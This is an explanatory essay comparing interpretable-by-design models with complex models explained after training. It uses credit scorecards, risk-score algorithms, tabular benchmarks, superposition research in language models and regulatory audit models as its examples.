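# Should high-stakes AI be interpretable by design, or is it enough to explain it after training?

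## The two ways to make an AI system open to inspection

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. It matters most where a wrong output can lead to a denied loan, a missed diagnosis or wrongful detention, and it has also become a safety question for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Whoever oversees such a system can require a model simple enough to understand directly, or accept one that isn't and rely on methods that explain it or analyze its internal workings after training. Some people would do neither and judge the system by how it performs in tests.

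Readable models came first. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a points system for parole that scored a candidate's criminal history and background from 0 to 21 and used the total to estimate his chance of staying out of trouble. Doctors have used a similar system, the Apgar score, to assess newborn babies since 1952. Risk scores like these are often short enough to memorise. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) call them arguably the last century's most popular predictive models for high-stakes decisions.

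### One loan, two models

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, fitted a scorecard to a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days or more behind on a debt within two years, and five lines hold all of its points:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
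| Share of revolving credit in use, to the nearest tenth (at most 1.5) | 10 × the share |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any previous delinquency | +9 |

An invented applicant of 40 has drawn 60% of her credit limits, has nine open accounts including a mortgage, and once fell behind on a debt. She gets 6 points for the balances, 1 for the number of accounts, minus 1 for the mortgage and 9 for the late payment, which makes 15. A second table turns totals into probabilities: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 or more. Her predicted risk is therefore 26.8%, and a lender with a limit of 10% would refuse her or review her application. She can check the sum herself and see that clearing her balances would bring her down to 9 points and a risk of 2.8%. Anyone who reads the card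 can also see that, oddly, going from 9 points to 10 multiplies the predicted risk by five, from 2.8% to 14.0%.

The lender could instead run the same application through an ensemble of several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests and outputs a small number, and the model adds up the numbers and converts the sum into a probability. Each step is simple, but the effect of one late payment now depends on the applicant's age, her balances and anything else the trees test alongside it, and nobody can keep track of several hundred trees at once. To give her reasons, the lender runs another program, such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of her result in a form that looks much like a scorecard.

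In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, using records from the credit-scoring company FICO. To explain an applicant's result on their 16-variable scorecard, they compared the applicant's points on each variable with the average applicant's. For their ensemble of boosted trees, they used a program called iBreakDown, which adds the variables one at a time and records how the prediction changes. The variables' contributions depended on the order in which they were added, so the researchers averaged over several orders, which approximates SHAP. A scorecard doesn't have this ambiguity, because its points add up to the same total in any order. Bücker and colleagues still concluded that the two kinds of model allow comparable interpretations,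 and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether they do.

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Rudin (2018) adds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that what counts as interpretable varies with the domain, and that models range from those a person can understand as a whole to those with only a light constraint on their form, such as a rule that risk must never fall as debt rises. The ensemble, like most neural networks, is a complex model, meaning that no person can follow its computation directly. The list of reasons from SHAP is a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

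Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, which is a stricter standard than agreement on outputs. As Rudin points out, a stand-in can reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions while using different inputs. For example, it might match a lender's refusals by using postcode when the lender's model uses income. An interpretable model largely avoids this problem because its explanation is the computation. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a model as interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Lowering the points for a past delinquency from 9 to 5 reduces the applicant's total to 11, while editing the SHAP chart doesn't change her result.

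Post hoc decomposition also starts from a finished model, but it splits the model's internals, either its activations (the numbers that pass between layers) or its weights (the numbers set by training), into parts that researchers can name and test. They can switch a part off and see how the output changes, which gives them a check on faithfulness that a chart of input shares does not. The check is local, though, and Gao and colleagues note that many such findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

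### Ranking and calibration

Arguments about how much performance interpretable models lose usually rest on a measure called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model assigns risks of 30% and 12% to two borrowers who later default, and 22%, 8% and 3% to three who repay. The defaulter has the higher assigned risk in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Liu and colleagues' five-line card for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant had an AUC of 0.853 on patients outside its training data.

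AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, while calibration depends on their values. If a model is calibrated, about 14 of every 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 14% should default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all five predicted risks in the example would leave the AUC at 0.83, but a previously calibrated model would then predict only half the defaults that occur. Giving every borrower the average default rate as their predicted risk would make the predictions calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish one borrower from another.

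Nor do the two measures settle whether a model leads to good decisions, which is Chi and Birbil's main concern. They use a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

Here N is the number of borrowers, p is the lender's cut-off, TP is the number of defaulters at or above it and FP is the number of repayers at or above it. With a cut-off of 10% the last factor is 1/9, so one wrongly flagged repayer subtracts a ninth of what one caught defaulter adds. With the original five risks, the lender catches both defaulters and flags one repayer, for a net benefit of 0.38. With the halved risks, the lender catches only one defaulter and still flags one repayer, so net benefit drops to 0.18 with no change in AUC. Chi and Birbil prove more generally that a high net benefit, summed over a range of cut-offs, guarantees a high AUC, but the reverse does not hold. A gap of 0.01 in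 AUC between a scorecard and an ensemble may therefore matter a great deal to a lender or not at all.

### Who inspects, and for what

To find mistakes, the developer mainly needs to see the shape of the relationship between each variable and default. When Bücker and colleagues built their scorecard, they saw that default rates did not consistently rise or fall with the time since an applicant's last delinquency, so they merged two bands to meet FICO's requirement that the relationship run in one direction. In their boosted trees, the curve for an external credit rating changed direction at the extremes. A developer who sees this has to find out whether the model has learned a real pattern or overfitted to a few unusual applicants.

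A bank's or hospital's validator checks the model independently of the people who made it. The validator needs enough documentation, data and code to rebuild the model, evidence that it still works on the bank's current applicants or the hospital's own patients, and a specialist's view of whether the relationships it has learned make sense. Bücker and colleagues describe an error that an accuracy test on past data could easily miss. Banks often add a second debtor to a loan when the first one looks weak, so loans with two debtors may default more often in the records. A model that learns this pattern will raise an applicant's score when the second debtor drops out.

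The reasons for one refusal are of little use to a regulator, which supervises many firms. It wants to know whether some combination of inputs acts as a proxy for race or sex across all applicants, and it would rather check this itself than rely on the firm's word.

Courts judge one person at a time, often using facts that no database holds. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. Those judges need to know what the score omits more than how it combines its terms.

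A person who is refused a loan wants to know whether the facts about her were right and what she could change. Even a correct answer about what to change may not help her. Either cutting her debt by $5,000 or finding a job that pays $500 more a week might reverse the decision, but as Rudin observes, the lender does not know which is easier for her.

The same model can satisfy some of these people and fail others. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One rule, for example, refuses applicants who have a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts. An applicant needs to see only the rule she met, which is a true and complete reason, but the validator still has pages of rules to read. Conversely, a plot of the ensemble's average response to each input may be what a validator wants, but Bücker and colleagues warn that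 when inputs interact, the response for an individual may not follow the average.

### Secret models and complex models

People call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, a distinction Rudin draws. COMPAS appears to belong only to the second group. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, belongs only to the first group. Anyone can download its roughly eight billion weights, but nobody can tell from them why it produced a given sentence.

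A disclosure order would open COMPAS to inspection, but it wouldn't help with Llama, which is already public. Outsiders can at least experiment on a complicated public model, but they may not even be able to run a secret one, however simple it is. Secrecy can also lead to complexity, because a short formula is easy to reconstruct from its outputs, which gives a company that sells predictions a reason to make its formula longer.

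### The same choice in language models

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Its inputs are words, with no short list of named factors to assign points to, so an inspector has to look at its internal units, called neurons. A neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at once.

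A developer who wants a readable language model can therefore either train it so that each unit represents one concept, or train it as usual and separate the mixed concepts later. The first option applies the scorecard's approach to neural networks, and the second is post hoc decomposition. Developers face this choice with models that have many thousands of units, and nobody has a list of the concepts in advance.

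*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, lists three strategies: create models without superposition, find the hidden directions in an ordinary model after training, or change training just enough to make those directions easier to find. Anthropic's researchers argued that a full list of a model's features could begin to support claims that it will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They expected that removing superposition was feasible but would carry "a large performance cost". Finding the directions after training leaves performance unchanged. They thought all three strategies looked very difficult for serious models.

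Anthropic's team dropped the first strategy within about a year. Bricken and colleagues reported that when they trained networks in which superposition was impossible, single neurons still mixed concepts because mixing gave better predictions. The team turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

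Since October 2026 researchers have disputed the premise itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata contends that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the same word, "John". In their samples a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That weakens the case for untangling, though a model with readable neurons would still not be readable if there were too many of them to follow. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already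 clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons must stay active in each of 23 open models to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per piece of text grew about twentyfold.

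## The case for requiring interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for requiring interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation added after training either could replace the model or is sometimes wrong about it. Suppose a lender uses a simple program to explain its ensemble model's decisions. If the program agreed with the ensemble on every possible applicant, the lender could use the program instead. If it disagrees on some applicants, say one in ten, its explanations for them are wrong, and someone reviewing a single application can't tell whether its explanation is one of the wrong ones.

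That reasoning is strongest against explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true, such as that the lender would have accepted this applicant with $2,000 less debt, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model. Rudin objects that narrow explanations leave out too much. One of her examples is the heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. For a photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same, so neither shows why the network gave one answer rather than the other.

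She also argues from her experience on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, which used free-text repair tickets, cable accounts going back to the 1890s and records from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model had learned, notice problems, correct the data and refit the model. The most accurate predictors they found were short models that had been through this cycle. If that is typical, comparisons of algorithms on one fixed dataset don't measure the main benefit of an interpretable model.

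We can't tell from one project how typical it is. Rudin also doesn't claim that only interpretable models expose bad data. She writes about a network that picked up the word "portable" on chest X-rays, and says that even a complex model with explanations would have revealed the problem.

Long forms also lead to data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if clerks enter more than 130 facts per form and get 1% of them wrong, over half of the forms will contain a mistake. If each form has exactly 130 facts and mistakes are independent, the share is 73%, compared with 5% for a form with five facts. But this is an argument for using few inputs, since a readable model with 130 inputs would be just as prone to these errors.

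These arguments wouldn't persuade a hospital if the interpretable model missed more patients, so a lot depends on Rudin's claim that the loss of accuracy is mostly a myth. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or the number of past defaults. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains for images and sound. She blames the myth partly on publishing habits. Reviewers often reject papers that report small improvements, so researchers leave out strong baselines and tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

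Older evidence also supports the case for requiring interpretable models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the decision the model is used for.

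### A ban and a duty to report

The stricter of two rules Rudin proposes would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the seller, and selling a complex model when an equally accurate interpretable one was available could count as false advertising. Companies would lose income, because few customers will pay per prediction for a formula that fits on a card. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could drive firms away from useful work.

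Her weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a complex model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth having, and the developer would have to try an interpretable method at least once.

Rudin later went further, and in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, for tasks that need no reasons, such as marking out regions of a medical image, and for cases where nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model.

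Both rules depend on how hard someone searches for an interpretable model. A firm that fits one careless logistic regression can truthfully report that it performs much worse than the complex model. A ban on complex models wherever an interpretable model performs as well is hard to apply if nobody has found that model yet. Rudin therefore needs a reason to expect such models to exist before anyone has searched for them.

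### Why an accurate simple model probably exists

Her reason is that the same data usually allow many good models. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of one killing disagree. Write L(f) for the loss of a model f, meaning some measure of its error, f* for the best model in a class F, and ε for a small margin. The Rashomon set is then

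R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

that is, every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the best. Rudin and colleagues show the effect on FICO's credit data, where six of the seven kinds of model they tried had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.806. The models reached these results by different routes. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of an additive model by only 1%.

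A large Rashomon set contains simple models if every complex model has a simple one close to it. Suppose the simple models form a smaller class within a class of complex ones, and every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how differently two models behave. Any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains at least one simple model. If the balls don't overlap, the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises the minimum number of simple models it must contain.

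The argument is weakest on δ. Rudin and colleagues cite a proof that any ensemble of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but that tree may be far too deep for anyone to read. The case for a readable tree rests on a looser claim, that shallow trees come close to deeper ones as long as the deeper ones haven't overfitted.

Noise, meaning the part of an outcome that the inputs can't predict, makes the set larger. An invented example has 400 past borrowers, with 100 in each of four groups defined by whether they have a late payment and whether their balances are high. These two yes-or-no facts allow 16 possible rules for predicting default. Without noise, borrowers default exactly when they have both a late payment and high balances. With noise, chance reverses 40% of the outcomes in every group, so 60 of the 100 borrowers with both problems default, as do 40 of the 100 in each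 other group.

| Predict default for | Errors without noise | Errors with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a late payment and high balances | 0% | 40% |
| Borrowers with a late payment | 25% | 45% |
| Borrowers with high balances | 25% | 45% |
| Borrowers with both problems or neither | 25% | 45% |
| Nobody | 25% | 45% |
| Any of the other 11 rules | 50% or more | 50% or more |

If the Rashomon set includes every rule whose accuracy is within five percentage points of the best, it has one member in the world without noise and five in the noisy world. Two of those five use a single fact. A lender that required a one-fact rule would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy in the world without noise, but only 5 in the noisy world.

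The example also shows that the argument can support a model that is useless to a lender. The noisy set includes the rule that predicts default for nobody, because the margin is as wide as the best rule's entire advantage over having no model. A claim that two models are "about equally accurate" therefore means little without comparing the gap between them to the better model's improvement over having no model.

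Lesia Semenova, Rudin and co-authors traced a longer path from noise to simplicity in 2023 and proved it for specific cases. Rudin and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to the next.
2. The gap between performance on training data and on new data grows, so flexible models overfit more easily.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices this and moves to a simpler class.
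4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all the models comes close to the best one.

The ball-packing argument then suggests that an even simpler class of models would do nearly as well. The early steps become weaker as the data grow, because random errors average out over more cases. A bank with millions of loans can learn patterns that a clinic with 500 patients can't, however noisy each outcome is.

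Noise also varies by task. Rudin and colleagues expect plenty of it in predictions of reoffending, loan default and hospital readmission, which all depend on events long after the prediction. They accept that the Rashomon set, the group of models with nearly the best accuracy, can be tiny when a complicated rule determines the outcome without any chance. This is why a complex model is harder to explain than to replace. A finished ensemble is a complicated rule without noise, so a simple approximation of it will generally lose accuracy, while a simple model fitted to what borrowers did may lose none.

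### How developers find such models

An argument that a good simple model exists doesn't produce one, and the search is hard. Rule lists show why. A rule list is a chain of if-then conditions in which the first match decides the case. An algorithm called CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, a three-rule list that gets 30% of cases wrong costs 0.33. Adding a fourth rule that cuts the errors to 29.5% would bring the cost to 0.335, so CORELS leaves it out. Checking every possible list could take a laptop, as Rudin puts it, "perhaps until the end of the universe". CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them unseen. For example, a partial list's errors on the cases it has already decided can't be undone by later rules, so if those errors and the price of its rules already exceed the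 best total found, no continuation is worth checking. On a Florida dataset about reoffending, CORELS found the optimal list in under a minute.

Scorecards need whole-number points, and rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to hurt accuracy. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly for whole-number points from −10 to 10, with a penalty for each input it uses. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to do this by hand.

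Traditional decision-tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at each step and never revise it. Rudin warns that the resulting tree may use 200 conditions where five would do. A newer algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the best tree as a whole and can save time by taking its candidate splits from an ensemble of boosted trees. On the FICO data, it took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with about 72% accuracy, about the same as the complex models.

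Rudin and colleagues report that CART, a greedy algorithm from 1984, rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set. But Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that greedy trees were, if anything, slightly more accurate than GOSDT's. GOSDT's trees took up to about a hundred times longer to train, and the main benefit of the extra computing is that the trees are much smaller. The two findings are compatible because the tree search behind Rudin and colleagues' result penalises size as well as error.

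A generalized additive model gives each input a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model uses a curve to set each input's contribution, then adds the contributions to get a score. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic function turns the score into a probability. A curve can represent, for instance, a risk that falls until the age of 50 and then levels off. Anyone can plot the curve and read off what the input contributes at each value. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes linear models and scorecards as special cases of additive models.

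Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) fits these curves with the method behind boosted trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm fits a shallow tree to the current errors using only one input, adds the result to that input's curve, and moves on to the next input, cycling through all of them many times. It also detects pairs of inputs that matter jointly and adds terms for them. Finally, it averages the curves from several models trained on different subsamples. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and a prediction is the sum of one entry from each.

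The best answer to the objection that an accurate interpretable model may not exist may be algorithms that return the whole Rashomon set, meaning every model of a given type that performs within a chosen margin of the best. TreeFARMS, the earliest, does this for sparse decision trees. For one dataset on reoffending, researchers displayed the 1,365 best trees in a tool that lets an expert browse them and choose, say, one in which predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. Similar algorithms exist for scorecards and sparse additive models. Finding the whole set takes far more computation than finding one model, but Rudin and colleagues say it takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size.

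### What comparisons across many datasets show

In January 2026, Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable methods. They used 216 real-world tables, testing nine methods on the 137 where the task was to predict a quantity and seven on the 79 where it was to choose between two classes. Some methods were in both groups. They tuned every method separately on each table, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

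The EBM ranked first in regression. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came next, along with a neural version of the additive model and a linear model with added polynomial terms. Plain linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour methods ranked near the bottom. The order mostly held when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. The EBM did worse on tables with many inputs relative to rows.

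In classification, by contrast, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues also could not use a table's size, balance or shape to predict which method would perform best on it. This matters for Rudin's duty to report because a developer who tries only one interpretable method may easily pick the wrong one.

The study included no complex models, so it can't show how much performance is lost by using interpretable ones. Kruschel and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a comparison centred on additive models, and Billa and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability. No other modern additive model in the comparison beat either the EBM or the neural additive model on both measures.

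Direct figures for the EBM against XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, come from a benchmark by the EBM's own developers that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The table reports AUCs. On income, the EBM's curves and pairwise terms recover everything that logistic regression loses. On the other two datasets there was little to recover, and in Liyanage and Thayasivam's own run on heart disease, the EBM scored 0.887, slightly below the logistic regression in the table. Three datasets are too few to establish a general tie.

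Linear models can fail badly, too. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared logistic regression with XGBoost on seven datasets using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regression was slightly worse on credit risk (0.701 against 0.716) and moderately worse on income (0.782 against 0.815). But it scored far lower on forest cover types (0.476 against 0.942) and car ratings (0.358 against 0.974). The paper was introducing a rival model, so Rudin's warning about carelessly tuned baselines applies. But a single decision tree reached 0.844 on forest cover and 0.932 on cars, so much of the gap came from using a linear model.

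Complex models have improved since Rudin wrote. At that time, the strongest ones for tabular data were boosted trees and neural networks trained on one dataset at a time. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables, usually synthetic ones. Given a new table's labelled rows, it predicts the remaining rows without further training. On the original leaderboard of *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, TabPFN was below tuned boosted trees. By September 2026 the newest version was well above them, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs.

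*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an October 2026 leaderboard that shows how far linear models are behind on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. The ratings are Elo scores, computed from head-to-head results as in chess, and the gap is the average shortfall from the best method on each dataset.

| Method | Regression: rating | Regression: gap | Classification: rating | Classification: gap |
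|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,383 | 5.9% | 1,377 | 13.3% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,170 | 7.9% | 1,143 | 21.6% |
| Random forest | 924 | 14.4% | 962 | 27.6% |
| Linear model | 793 | 24.5% | 949 | 31.0% |

On the usual Elo scale, these ratings mean that boosted trees would beat a linear model on about nine in ten regression datasets and three in four classification datasets. In classification, the linear model roughly ties with the random forest, a complex model that many organisations still use.

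The BeyondArena leaderboard can't fully test Rudin's claim because linear models are the only interpretable ones among its 41 methods. It has no EBM or other additive model. Boosted additive models may perform as well as XGBoost, but XGBoost is no longer the standard to match, and a tie with it is weak evidence of how they compare with TabPFN-3.5. Claims from before 2025 that interpretable models lose nothing on tabular data need testing again.

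The accuracy gap between interpretable and complex models may be smaller in practice than on benchmarks. Lenders and hospitals use past data to predict future outcomes, or apply a model at a site that supplied no training data. Prior Labs report that on datasets of this kind, and on very large ones, tuned neural networks did better than TabPFN-3.5, though the two were level on tables of up to 100,000 rows. This narrows the foundation models' lead but doesn't help interpretable models, because the neural networks are complex too. Rudin and colleagues say that researchers have had to assemble special "hard" datasets because algorithms rarely differ on ordinary ones. Benchmarks built from those datasets would exaggerate the gap a typical bank would see.

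### What counts as simple

Any rule favouring interpretable models needs a definition of which models qualify. Rudin lets the definition vary by field, but often favours short models for structured data because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Attempts to measure interpretability have produced odd results. For example, Billa and colleagues note that Kruschel and colleagues' criteria gave decision trees a low score, although a small tree is among the easiest models to follow.

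Under a loose definition, many models would count as interpretable. Elhadri and colleagues, for example, call their model fully interpretable. It is a neural network containing a sparse autoencoder, and it predicts from a weighted sum of features, each labelled with a short rule where the software can find one. It scored 0.955 on the car data, close to XGBoost. But on the forest data, it uses an average of 115 active features per prediction. On a spam dataset, the rules covered only 31% to 56% of the examples that strongly activated the features they were supposed to describe.

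In an additive model, different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. John (2025) points this out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use. If income and credit limit always rise together, for example, a lender's model can assign the effect entirely to income, entirely to the limit, or to any mix of the two. Each version's curves accurately show what that model computes, but the lender cannot learn from them which input matters.

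Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage because an expert can choose the version that makes the most sense. The choice also affects the people being judged. In the noisy example above, the rule based on late payments and the rule based on high balances are equally simple and both wrong 45% of the time, but they give different predictions for 200 of the 400 borrowers.

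## The case for accepting complex models that are explained afterwards

Rudin's claim that interpretable models lose little accuracy applies only to data in tables with meaningful columns. A chest X-ray or a page of text has no such columns. People who would accept complex models usually start with these cases, where no available interpretable model performs as well. Some go further and argue that even in lending, where good interpretable models exist, regulators can do better by auditing complex models than by forbidding them.

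### When a requirement amounts to a ban

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, reports that many attempts to train networks with readable activations have produced weaker models, and that superposition returned anyway. Part of the difficulty is that designers need some idea of the steps in a task before they can build a model that follows them readably. No person can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, though AI systems can. Even for addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock, a small network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after analysing the network's internal workings.

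A law that required interpretable models for such tasks would leave developers with no lawful model to use. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, warned that a legal right to explanation would need technology that could explain black boxes. Without it, they wrote, the right would remain a "dead letter" or "just outlaw many such systems". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, worried more broadly that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks. Transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but still hold back health care if they predict less well.

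But a ban may sometimes be the right outcome. A requirement can apply to just one use of a technology, such as sentencing, which courts have always done without language models. Most of this argument also doesn't apply to Rudin's proposals, because they make exceptions where nobody can build a suitable interpretable model. The argument therefore works mainly against a blanket requirement.

Defenders of complex models can reply that existing procedures also make mistakes, and that a ban harms patients whose tumours the banned model would have caught. To support this argument, they need evidence that the complex model does better in actual use. For text, the argument also depends on how far language models built to be interpretable lag behind other language models.

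### Interpretability is more than one property

A requirement that models be interpretable needs a test for which ones pass, but Lipton argues that people use "interpretable" to mean several different things. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. In a looser sense, it is interpretable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. People may also mean that they understand the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, which they can't do for a deep network.

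A linear model can pass the test on training and fail the other two. Nobody can work through hundreds of inputs in their head, so a linear model with that many may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model also often needs inputs that engineers have combined and transformed by hand until a reader no longer knows what they stand for. Networks tend to use rawer data, so at least their inputs are familiar.

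Even a familiar input can have a misleading weight. Lipton points out that flu vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A more extreme case appears in the credit-card lending figures in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), for which Blattner, Nelson and Spiess fitted a linear regression that predicts default from eight inputs. Two of the inputs record whether the borrower's most recent premium card has no balance on file and whether it has no credit limit on file. One has a weight of +9.50 and the other −9.49, while none of the remaining six exceeds 0.06 in size. The two inputs are evidently near-duplicates whose effects almost cancel, but a reader who saw only one of these weights would think that input was the most important in the file.

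A careful modeller would delete one of the duplicates. The best answer to Lipton is similar, since a rule can require a model to have few inputs with plain meanings, which would exclude a bloated linear model. Lipton also warns that post hoc methods designed to satisfy people can produce plausible but misleading reasons, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" for decisions that disguised racial discrimination.

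But if a strict definition of interpretability excludes a linear model with 500 inputs, the fact that such a model performs as well as boosted trees isn't evidence that interpretable models can match complex ones. *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on EU law, also argues that requiring inherently interpretable models might add little to anyone's understanding.

### Auditing a model that the regulator can't fully read

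Suppose a regulator can take in only part of a lender's model. It can force the lender to use a model simple enough to read in full, or it can allow a complex one and inspect some of it. Blattner and colleagues compare these policies mathematically, under the following assumptions:

- The lender wants the smallest average squared error in predicting repayment, and its model can take any form.
- The regulator has an ideal model of its own, for example one that gives minority applicants somewhat higher scores, and wants the lender's model to be as close to it as possible.
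- The regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, but can follow only a linear regression on a few inputs.

If a regulator requires simple models, the lender's whole model is a regression on a few inputs, and the regulator can dictate all of it. In an audit of a complex model, the regulator regresses the model's predictions on a few inputs and dictates the weights this regression must produce. The lender has to meet that requirement but can design the rest of the model freely.

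Call the lender's preferred model f and the regulator's g. Let U(h) be the average squared error left over when the best regression on a few inputs tries to reproduce h. The audit is better for the regulator exactly when

U(f − g) < U(g)

The right-hand side is the loss from requiring a simple model, which is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a few inputs can't capture. The left-hand side is the loss from relying on an audit, which is the part of the two parties' disagreement that a few inputs can't capture. Requiring simplicity therefore sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily when good prediction is complicated and the disagreement is small or easy to describe. It is the better policy when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model comes close to the regulator's ideal.

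In an invented example, default risk depends on two unrelated facts, a past default and a home-equity credit line, and the regulator can follow a model's use of only one. The regulator and the lender agree about past defaults. The regulator fears a recession and wants a credit line to add 6 percentage points to the predicted risk, but the lender would add only 3. A simple model based on past defaults ignores credit lines, so its error is 6 points. If the regulator instead allows a complex model and audits how it treats past defaults, the error is 3 points, so the audit is better. If the lender wanted to subtract 2 points, the same audit would leave an error of 8 points, and the simple model would be better. Auditing how the complex model treats credit lines would remove the error in both cases.

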